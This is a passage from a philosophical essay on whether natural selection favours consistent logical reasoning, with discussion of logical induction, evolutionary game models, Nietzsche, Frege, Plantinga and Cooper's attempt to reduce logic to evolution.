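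Such a small lead is enough only because the first agent to answer correctly takes the whole prize. If both agents instead keep working and gain from every correct answer, they tie on one-step problems, because the careless agent attempts 1/0.99 times as many problems as the other and gets 99 per cent of them right. It falls behind on longer problems and would have to be much faster to do better. The next table assumes that it takes half as long per step and that a single error ruins the plan.

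| Steps in each plan | Chance that the careless agent makes no error | Its correct plans for every 100 by the flawless agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 198 |
| 20 | 82% | 164 |
| 68 | 50.5% | 101 |
| 100 | 37% | 73 |
| 200 | 13% | 27 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1 |

The careless agent does much better on short plans but almost never completes a very long one. This fits Schechter's suggestion that planning made reliable deduction worth having. The table is also based on the assumption that a failed plan wastes only time. If each failure lost twice as much as a success gained, the flawless agent would already be ahead at 20 steps.

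Bumblebees face a similar choice between speed and accuracy. Wang, Chittka and Ings (2018), in *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics Under Different Levels of Predation*, trained bees to distinguish artificial flowers in two similar shades of yellow, with the better reward in the darker ones. They then put model crab spiders on a quarter of the darker flowers, with mechanical arms that held a visiting bee for two seconds. The quickest bee inspected each flower for 0.31 seconds and the slowest for 1.31. Bees that decided faster collected nectar faster until the spiders were added, after which the more accurate bees did better.

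No tactic was best in both conditions, so a changing environment could preserve both kinds of bee. The experiment is only indirect evidence about reasoning, since the bees were telling colours apart. Wang and colleagues also measured nectar, not survival or offspring.

### A reasoner that is consistent only in the limit

If full consistency is out of reach, we can ask what a good reasoner with limited time should do instead. Probabilities make the difficulty especially clear. If one statement implies another, a coherent reasoner must assign the second at least as high a probability as the first. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because in classical logic every statement implies any provable truth of arithmetic. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the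 digit. To be coherent about all of arithmetic, it would need to know every provable fact in advance, which no computer could do.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that starts out incoherent and improves. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 60 per cent means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 60 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems, and the reasoner adjusts its prices every day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader who can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as the square or cube.

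This pushes the reasoner towards coherence. Suppose a program takes a number and prints a single digit, and the reasoner gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that it prints 0 for the input 7, and also 0.6 to the claim that it prints 1. A trader can make a Dutch book worth at least 20 cents by selling a share in each claim, even if nobody has run the program. If the reasoner made the same mistake for the inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must stop making the mistake at some point. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses a similar trader to show that the reasoner's prices converge, because a trader could buy low and sell high forever if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents.

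This demands more than coherence in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that a reasoner can approach coherence in the limit and still have any beliefs at all at a given time. For example, it could be certain of both claims about the program until the day it ran the program. A logical inductor learns patterns much earlier. If nobody can find a shortcut for predicting the digits of π, the inductor learns to give each far-off digit about a 10 per cent chance of being 7.

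A logical inductor is still incoherent on every day, because it has by then given a probability above zero to only finitely many statements, although infinitely many are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues do not promise that it will learn quickly, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". A trader could take 20 cents from it a million times before it improved, which would ruin a creature with limited money.

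Every real mind that has opinions about the whole of arithmetic is inconsistent, in the sense that its probabilities violate some logical constraint, though a mind with opinions about only ten simple statements could be perfectly coherent. If selection eliminated every inconsistent mind, no mind with opinions about all of arithmetic would be left. Selection can still favour minds whose inconsistencies are harder to find and exploit. An inconsistency that an exploiter would need a thousand years to find is harmless for now, but a faster computer could make it exploitable.

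### When others respond to the fault

An agent can also benefit from a fault because others know about it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people sometimes gain by being unable to back down, and that threats have little effect on someone who cannot understand them. Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as anger and guilt can commit people to act against their interests, and that this commitment can benefit them if others recognise the emotion in advance.

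Suppose a farmer has a crop worth 100 and a raider can steal 30 of it. If the farmer chased the raider, he would lose another 40 and the raider would lose 50, and he would not get the stolen crop back. A calm farmer who cares only about wealth therefore lets the raider go. The raider expects this, so he steals, and the farmer ends up with 70. A hot-tempered farmer would chase him anyway. If the raider knows this, he expects to gain 30 and lose 50, so he stays away and the farmer keeps all 100.

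If the raider doesn't know about the farmer's temper, he steals, the farmer chases him, and the farmer is left with 30. Let *v* be the chance that a raider recognises a hot temper. The hot-tempered farmer then averages 100*v* + 30(1 − *v*), which is more than the calm farmer's 70 only if *v* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Calm farmers who learned to look furious would make a hot temper harder to recognise and so reduce this advantage.

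When raiders cannot tell which farmers are hot-tempered, they have to go by how common hot tempers are. Stealing is worthwhile as long as fewer than 60 per cent of farmers would give chase. Above that level nobody steals, and calm farmers are as safe as hot-tempered ones. Selection then favours neither type, so drift could bring the share of hot-tempered farmers below 60 per cent. The raids would start again, and the hot-tempered farmers would do worse.

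A farmer who chases raiders because he wants revenge more than he wants 40 units of crop has consistent preferences. A farmer who wants only wealth, and chases raiders because he fails to work out that this would lose him more than letting them go, would deter them just as well. His reasoning error protects him, and correcting it would make him poorer.

Economists have developed a theory of which preferences selection would favour when they affect how others behave. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, credits Frank, along with Güth and Yaari, with starting it. Her example can describe two people who fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first person's fitness is

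(10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*²,

so each person's effort makes the other's less productive. If both want only to maximise their own fitness, each chooses an effort of 4 and has a fitness of 16. Now a spiteful person arrives, who values their own fitness minus half of the other person's. If both know what the other wants, the spiteful one fishes harder, at 4.52, and the other responds by cutting back to 3.87. The spiteful person's fitness is about 16.02, while the other's is about 14.98. Spite therefore spreads when it is rare.

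The spiteful type doesn't take over, because when two spiteful people meet, they fish too hard and each has a fitness of only 14.81. If there are only these two types and they meet at random, the population settles at about 13 per cent spiteful. If any degree of spite or kindness is possible, Alger's formula gives a stable population in which everyone values their own fitness minus one fifth of the other person's. Each then has a fitness of about 15.6, so selection has left everyone worse off than when they cared only about themselves.

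The result reverses when each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in hunting whales together. Selection then favours people who care somewhat about their partner, because their visible commitment leads the partner to work harder too. But Alger reports that when preferences are hidden, people who maximise their own fitness prevail, provided the population is large and people meet at random. If relatives tend to meet, selection favours people who give some weight to how they would do if everyone acted as they do.

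The people in these models all have consistent preferences and choose what best satisfies them. The theory therefore shows that selection can favour aims other than fitness, but not that it favours contradiction. Schelling's argument goes further, since an agent that cannot reason about its interests cannot be talked out of a threat. But the agent loses this protection when it meets another that cannot back down, and both then have to fight.

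### Sheltered agents

Some agents survive because they have no rival that could replace them. The nerve fibres of the vertebrate eye run in front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which gives every vertebrate a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot, but they do not compete with us on land, and no vertebrate without a blind spot has appeared. A reasoning fault shared by every member of a species could likewise last until mutation, migration or an engineer introduced a rival without it.

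*Agency and Coherence* argues that rivals also make an agent's incoherence more harmful, since coherent agents can exploit it much as a trader does in a money pump. The essay suggests that most machine-learning models don't face rivals like this, because developers usually train them alone. Training still puts some pressure on them to be coherent, since it favours whatever does the task better, but less than they would face among clever opponents.

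Wealth can have the same effect as the absence of rivals. Suppose an heir owns £10 million, earns 3 per cent a year after inflation and lives on £100,000. He can lose the other £200,000 every year without becoming poorer. A trader who charged him £3 for each trip round a cycle of his preferences could take him round it 180 times a day indefinitely. A consistent investor with the same fortune would save that money and grow richer, so the heir's share of total wealth would shrink, but he would not go bankrupt. He would lose this protection if his investments failed or the trader charged more.

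Other agents depend on a protector. After thousands of years of breeding, adult silk moths cannot fly, and the species survives because people feed the caterpillars to sell silk. If nobody wanted silk, most of the moths would soon die out. Small children contradict themselves and misjudge dangers, but their parents feed and correct them. Correction can remove the fault before the protection ends, while an agent that is only fed stays vulnerable. Protection is also likely to last longer if it benefits the protector. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants, but an investor who pays a badly run firm's debts has less money for the next one.

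A single agent that belongs to no population is outside selection, because selection changes how common one kind of agent is relative to others. A castaway with three huts might prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. He would move every day to the hut he prefers to his current one, wasting an hour each time. If fish are plentiful, he can do this until he dies of old age. If fish became scarce, the lost hour could be fatal, and a trader who arrived by ship could charge him for each move. If he had children who differed from him and from one another, they would form a population on which selection could act.

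Being alone protects the castaway only because his fault is in his preferences. A castaway who ignored cause and effect could starve even with no rivals, like the forager with the reversed rule.

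## Whether survival shows that logic is correct

Even if none of these shelters lasted and every mind that ignored logic died out, the survivors' logic might not be correct. Nietzsche made this point in 1882 in *The Gay Science*, where he wrote that innumerable beings who made inferences differently from us perished, but "their ways might have been truer".

Nietzsche's example is an animal that is slow to treat two things as the same. It hesitates when a berry looks slightly different from yesterday's, or when a shape in the trees looks slightly different from the last wolf. Nietzsche thought that no two things are really equal, so the hesitant animal was right, but it died because animals that treated similar things as equal ate and fled sooner. He called their habit illogical and thought that logic grew out of it. He also thought that everything is always changing, and that beings who failed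 to notice this did better than those who saw everything "in flux".

We can see why he called the habit illogical by imagining a row of a hundred mushrooms in which each looks the same as the next. The mushrooms at one end are edible and those at the other are poisonous. A forager who treated "looks the same" as "is the same" could reason one step at a time from the first mushroom to the hundredth, decide it was safe to eat, and die. But a forager who never generalised from one mushroom to another would find very little to eat.

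The hasty animal's mistake, like the jumpy antelope's, is in its premises. Once it has decided that a shape is a wolf, it can reason validly about where to run. Nietzsche therefore gives no example of a better rule of inference that died out. But he is right that a way of thinking can last without being true. In the preceding section of his book, he writes that the strength of knowledge depends on its age and on how far it has become a condition of life, not on its degree of truth.

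### An argument that relies on its conclusion

The inference from survival to correctness seems to go like this:

1. If our rules of inference are correct, minds that use them will outlast minds that do not.
2. Minds that use them have outlasted the others.
3. Therefore, our rules of inference are correct.

This argument has the same invalid form as the hiker's inference from tracks to a bear. A mind that relied on the hiker's rule could use the same argument to defend the rule, and would find the defence convincing.

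A better version of the argument is that logic's correctness best explains survival. But we need logic to compare explanations, both to work out what each implies and to check whether it conflicts with the evidence. The argument is therefore circular, in much the same way as Hume found the defence of induction circular.

Whether the circularity matters depends on the argument's purpose. In *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, Schechter (2010) distinguishes explaining how our logical beliefs come to be reliable from explaining why we are justified in holding them. A scientist who studies how eyes work has to use her own eyes to read the instruments, and this does not weaken her explanation. An evolutionary explanation of our reliability can use logic in the same way. But it would not persuade someone who doubted *modus ponens*, because they would have no reason to accept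 the explanation's steps.

We can trust our reasoning without first explaining why it is reliable, just as people gained knowledge by sight for thousands of years without understanding vision. Schechter thinks we should worry only if we have good reason to believe that no explanation exists. He borrows an example from Hartry Field, in which someone claims to have mostly true beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal. We would be very suspicious of this claim if we had good reason to doubt that anything connected the person's beliefs with the village. An evolutionary account can remove that kind of suspicion about logic without proving that logic is correct.

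The doubter has a similar problem, since any argument against deduction has to use deduction. The simplest inferences may also need no outside support. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, point out that we need sensory evidence to justify inferring "it's warm" from "it's sunny", but not to justify inferring "it's sunny" from "it's sunny". If other basic inferences are like the second, we can rely on them without knowing which animals survived.

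### Rival logics

Selection could certainly eliminate some logics. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from P, infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q", infer Q. An animal that used it could reach any conclusion in two steps. For example, it could go from "the cup holds water" to "the cup holds water tonk the sea is boiling", and from there to "the sea is boiling".

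The logics that philosophers seriously defend are much more alike. *Intuitionistic* logic comes from the work of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it. It does without the rule that takes us from "not not-A" to A, and without the general law that either A or not-A. To see the difference, consider the claim that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can give a rational number. A classical mathematician can argue as follows:

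- √2 to the power √2 is either rational or irrational.
- If it is rational, it is the example we want.
- If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The result is √2 to the power 2, which is 2, so this is the example we want.

An intuitionist rejects this argument because it assumes that the number is either rational or irrational without proving which. The intuitionist can still accept the conclusion, because √2 to the power log₂ 9 is 3 and log₂ 9 is irrational.

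An animal could probably live its whole life without meeting a case in which classical, intuitionist and paraconsistent logic led to different actions. Where an animal can settle a question by looking, such as whether a predator is in the second grove, intuitionists agree that the predator is either there or not, and reason as classical logicians do. People who use Priest's paraconsistent logic as he advises also reason classically unless they suspect a contradiction. In humans, selection cannot remove a fault that lowers fitness by less than about 1 in 40,000, and it is hard to see how rejecting the classical proof about √2 could do that much harm.

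Schechter's argument that valid rules are simpler to use does not decide between these logics either, since an intuitionist can use all the classical rules except one. Schechter assumes only that classical logic is "at least approximately correct". Martin (2025), in *Epistemology of Logic*, argues from logicians' actual practice that they choose between rival logics much as scientists choose between theories.

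### Field's objection

Schechter reports in a note a more abstract objection that Field raised in 1998. Field argued that it makes no sense to distinguish selection for following whatever logic is right from selection for following one specific logic that is in fact right. A similar distinction makes sense for predators, because if they had lived in the other grove, selection would have favoured animals that avoided that one. But we cannot ask in the same way what would have evolved if *modus ponens* had been invalid, because it could not have been.

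This is a problem for Schechter, who wants to explain why we have *reliable* rules, not just why we have these particular rules. Suppose the number of people who took the New York subway was prime on every day in March. An explanation of why each person did or did not travel each day would imply that every daily total was prime, but it would not explain why the totals were always prime.

We can answer part of Field's objection by comparing different rules instead of different logical facts. In the example of the two groves, the animal with the valid rule avoids the predator because its conclusion is true, while the animal with the invalid rule may meet the predator because its conclusion is false. So the truth of the conclusions helps explain which rule spreads. But this explanation works only for rules that lead to different conclusions about things like predators, so it gives no reason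 to think selection favoured classical logic over its serious rivals.

### True enough for long enough

Nozick raised a further doubt by suggesting that logical principles might be merely "true enough". In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he allowed that they might be true "only contingently", so that they could have been false. John Stuart Mill similarly thought that arithmetic seemed necessary only because of our early and constant experience of it.

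Selection would not correct a false belief about geometry if the errors it caused were too small to notice. Suppose people believe that the angles of any triangle drawn on the ground add up to exactly 180 degrees. On a globe the size of the Earth, the angles of a triangle with an area of one square kilometre add up to about 180.0000014 degrees, so farmers would never notice the error. But a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, has angles that add up to 270 degrees. People whose ancestors measured only fields might still find the false belief self-evident.

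The comparison is imperfect because we can describe the large triangle with another geometry. To describe a place where *modus ponens* failed, we would have to work out what followed from its failure, and it is unclear which rules we could use. But Nozick does not need to describe such a place to argue that a record of success on Earth is not enough by itself to show that a rule would work everywhere.

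Barry Stroud in 1981, and Nozick again in 2001, also questioned how selection could make us reliable about what is *necessarily* true, when it favors only true beliefs about the actual world. An animal benefits from knowing what it could do if a predator approached, but not from knowing what would be true if the world were utterly different. Schechter finds it hard to see how the second ability could be a by-product of the first. Selection might therefore explain why we have rules that can never fail, but not how we know that they can never fail.

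### Frege and Husserl on truth and belief

Frege and the philosopher Edmund Husserl objected to basing logic on any facts about how people think. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege mocked the idea that arithmetic depends on how our ideas of number evolved. If it did, he wrote, astronomers would have to hesitate before making calculations about the distant past, because creatures alive then might have believed that 2 × 2 = 5, and the struggle for existence might only later have replaced this with 2 × 2 = 4. On this view, 2 × 2 = 4 might also one day become 2 × 2 = 3.

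In the introduction to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, Frege explained the mistake by distinguishing being true from being taken to be true, even by everyone. A statement can be true even if everyone believes it is false, so eliminating everyone who believed it would not make it false.

Husserl further argued in his *Logical Investigations* (1900) that laws about how people think are approximate and we learn them by observing people, whereas the law that a statement and its negation cannot both be true is exact and we do not learn it that way. That law also does not imply that any thinkers exist. If we interpret it as the psychological law that nobody can believe a contradiction, it is plainly doubtful, as Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street show. Husserl also denied that the same judgement could be true for humans and false for another species, because this would conflict with what we mean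 by "true".

He compared a thinker to a calculating machine. Mechanics explains why certain figures appear on the machine, but only arithmetic explains why they are the right answer. We could add that a broken machine also obeys the laws of mechanics. If customers returned every machine that gave wrong answers, this would explain why the machines they kept gave right ones, but the returns would not make 7 + 5 equal 12.

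These objections seem decisive against the view that selection *makes* logic correct. They do not affect Schechter, who assumes that logical truths do not depend on us. Survival could still be some evidence that logic is correct, just as the customers' returns are some evidence about the machines.

### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in 1993 that if nobody designed our minds, their evolution gives us no reason to trust them. His target is the combination of evolution with *naturalism*, the view that there is no God or anything like God. In outline, he argues:

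1. If evolution and naturalism are both true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is low, or we cannot tell what it is.
2. Someone who believes in both should therefore stop believing that their faculties are reliable.
3. Someone who stops believing this should also stop believing everything else they believe.
4. This includes evolution and naturalism, so nobody should believe in both.

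By a *reliable* faculty, *Evolution versus Naturalism* means, roughly, one that delivers true beliefs in the great bulk of cases.

Plantinga supports the first step by pointing out that selection acts on behaviour, and that false beliefs can produce useful behaviour. He imagines an early human called Paul who would like a tiger to eat him. Whenever Paul sees a tiger, he thinks it probably won't eat him, so he runs off to look for one that will. He survives because his strange desire and his false belief together make him run away from tigers. Similarly, someone who believed that every tree was a "witch-tree" could pick fruit as successfully as anyone else.

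But Paul reasons well, since looking for another tiger makes sense given what he wants and believes. A believer in witch-trees can also reason validly about where to find fruit. So even if these examples give us reason to doubt our beliefs about the world, they give us much less reason to doubt our rules of inference.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga’s Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reply that Plantinga ignores which alternatives were available. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because a machine gun would have been useless. Selection could have produced people like Paul only if people with such beliefs and desires had existed, and Plantinga gives no reason to think they did. This reply uses premise 3 of the argument about selection, that rivals must exist, to explain why accurate minds might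 not have been replaced.

Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, answers the worry that what we believe might not affect what we do. He argues that the content of a belief may be conceptually linked to behaviour. For example, a brain state might count as the belief that there is water to the north partly because it leads thirsty people to walk north. If so, selection for brain states that lead people to water will also be selection for true beliefs about water, even if only the physical properties of those states cause the walking. Like the argument from charity, this argument depends on a disputed view of what beliefs are.

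Fitelson and Sober also object to treating a low or unknown probability as enough reason for doubt. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it should not conclude that the pack is abnormal. Even a good theory that gives each of 500 independent facts a 99 per cent chance of being true gives less than a 1 per cent chance that all of them are true. People who cannot say how probable special relativity is, given that birds fly, need not give up the theory. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, similarly denies that a low or unknown probability is in general enough to undermine a belief.

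The third step has another gap. Someone who doubts that 90 per cent of their beliefs are true may still be confident that half of them are. Plantinga replies that if each of 1,000 beliefs had about an even chance of being true, there would be almost no chance that three quarters of them were true. That is correct if the beliefs are independent, but beliefs from a single faculty are not. For example, good eyesight makes most of a person's beliefs about nearby trees true.

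Plantinga withdrew part of his case, a preliminary argument that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true, given that our minds are reliable. Fitelson and Sober pointed out that its probabilities were inconsistent. Suppose that evolution with naturalism and traditional theism are the only serious possibilities and are equally likely at first, and that the probability of reliable minds is 0.1 under the first and 1 under the second. The overall probability of reliable minds is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, but Plantinga had put it close to 1. Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, admitted the error but maintained that his main argument did not depend on the preliminary one. He also answered eleven other critics in the collection *Naturalism Defeated?*. More recently, *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?* (Marques Segundo, 2023) continues the dispute.

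A believer in God can answer a thoroughgoing sceptic no better than an evolutionist can. Fitelson and Sober note that theists who trust their reasoning because an honest God designed it have used that same reasoning to reach this conclusion. Evolutionists likewise have to judge the evidence for evolution with the minds they have. Evolved minds may well be worse at theory than at everyday perception, but *modus ponens* could help with both avoiding tigers and doing quantum physics.

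### Cooper's reduction of logic to evolution

William Cooper drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Plantinga's. In *The Evolution of Reason* (2001), he argued that the laws of logic are part of evolutionary theory. To explain how birds fly, we need both the physics of air and an account of how wings evolved. To explain reasoning, Cooper thought, we need only evolutionary theory, because "there are no separable laws of logic". If he is right, Nietzsche's lost beings could not have reasoned more truly than we do while being less fit, since nothing apart from evolution would make their logic truer.

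*Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process* (Miller, 2009) presents Cooper's derivation as a chain of reductions that starts with populations and ends with mathematics.

**From populations to decisions.** Suppose some animals have shells and dig when predators detect them, while others have no shells and run. Predators detect 20 per cent of the diggers and catch half of those, and they detect 60 per cent of the runners and catch 30 per cent of those. Then 90 per cent of the diggers and 82 per cent of the runners survive. If the survivors breed equally well, the ratio of runners to diggers falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 25 generations. A smuggler could make the same kind of calculation to choose between bluffing the coastguard in a speedboat and fleeing in a dinghy. Cooper thinks that selection eventually produced animals that make such calculations for themselves, and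 so behave as decision theory recommends.

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the agent acts as if it were using a single set of probabilities and a utility function, and we can work out both from its preferences.

**From probabilities to deductive logic.** Cooper counts a conclusion as following from some premises if we can make it as probable as we like by making each premise probable enough. Suppose an animal is 99 per cent sure that a predator is in one of two groves, and 99 per cent sure that it is not in the second. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is false is at most 2 per cent, so the animal should be at least 98 per cent sure that the predator is in the first. To be 99.9 per cent sure of the conclusion, the animal need only be 99.95 per cent sure of each premise. The hiker's rule fails this test, because someone can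 be certain that there are tracks, and that a bear would leave tracks, and still be certain that there is no bear.

**From logic to mathematics.** For this step, Cooper relies on the attempts by Frege, and by Whitehead and Russell, to derive mathematics from logic.

Miller objects that Cooper's derivation of deductive logic is circular. The usual axioms of probability already assume the basic laws of logic for "and", "or" and "not". For instance, they treat A and "not not-A" as the same event, so the two must have the same probability. Cooper can then derive the law of double negation only because he has already assumed it. Miller mentions that Karl Popper found axioms without this assumption, but Cooper would need a counterpart of Savage's theorem for them. Even then, the derivation would not cover all reasoning with "all" and "some".

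The other steps have problems too. Whitehead and Russell had to assume that there are infinitely many things, which doesn't seem to be a law of logic. Miller doubts that even people make rational decisions by estimating probabilities, so he calls it "sheer make-believe" that animals evolved to do so. The Allais paradox gives him some support, because people's choices in it don't fit any set of values.

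Cooper's reduction also does not lead to a single logic. He accepted that some reasonable models of evolution produce logics that differ significantly from the classical one. This is less surprising because selection can favour choices that violate the axioms of expected utility when a whole population shares the same risks. Savage's theorem might then not apply, leaving the next step of the reduction without the ordinary probabilities it starts from. Cooper saw that his view conflicted with classical logic, and *The Evolution of Reason* caricatures the traditional alternative as the belief that logic existed before the universe and that organisms later adjusted to it.

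Even a successful derivation might prove less than Cooper wanted. *Reducing logic* (2004) objects that logic might be derivable from many models, some unrelated to evolution. At best, Cooper has shown that logic is consistent with how populations evolve. Miller adds that the derivation is in one sense trivial, because the theorems of logic follow from any theory.

Miller thinks logic is useful because it helps us find our mistakes. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. Suppose a group's plan implies that they can wade across a river in May, and one of them remembers that the river is too deep then. They can give up the plan before anyone drowns.
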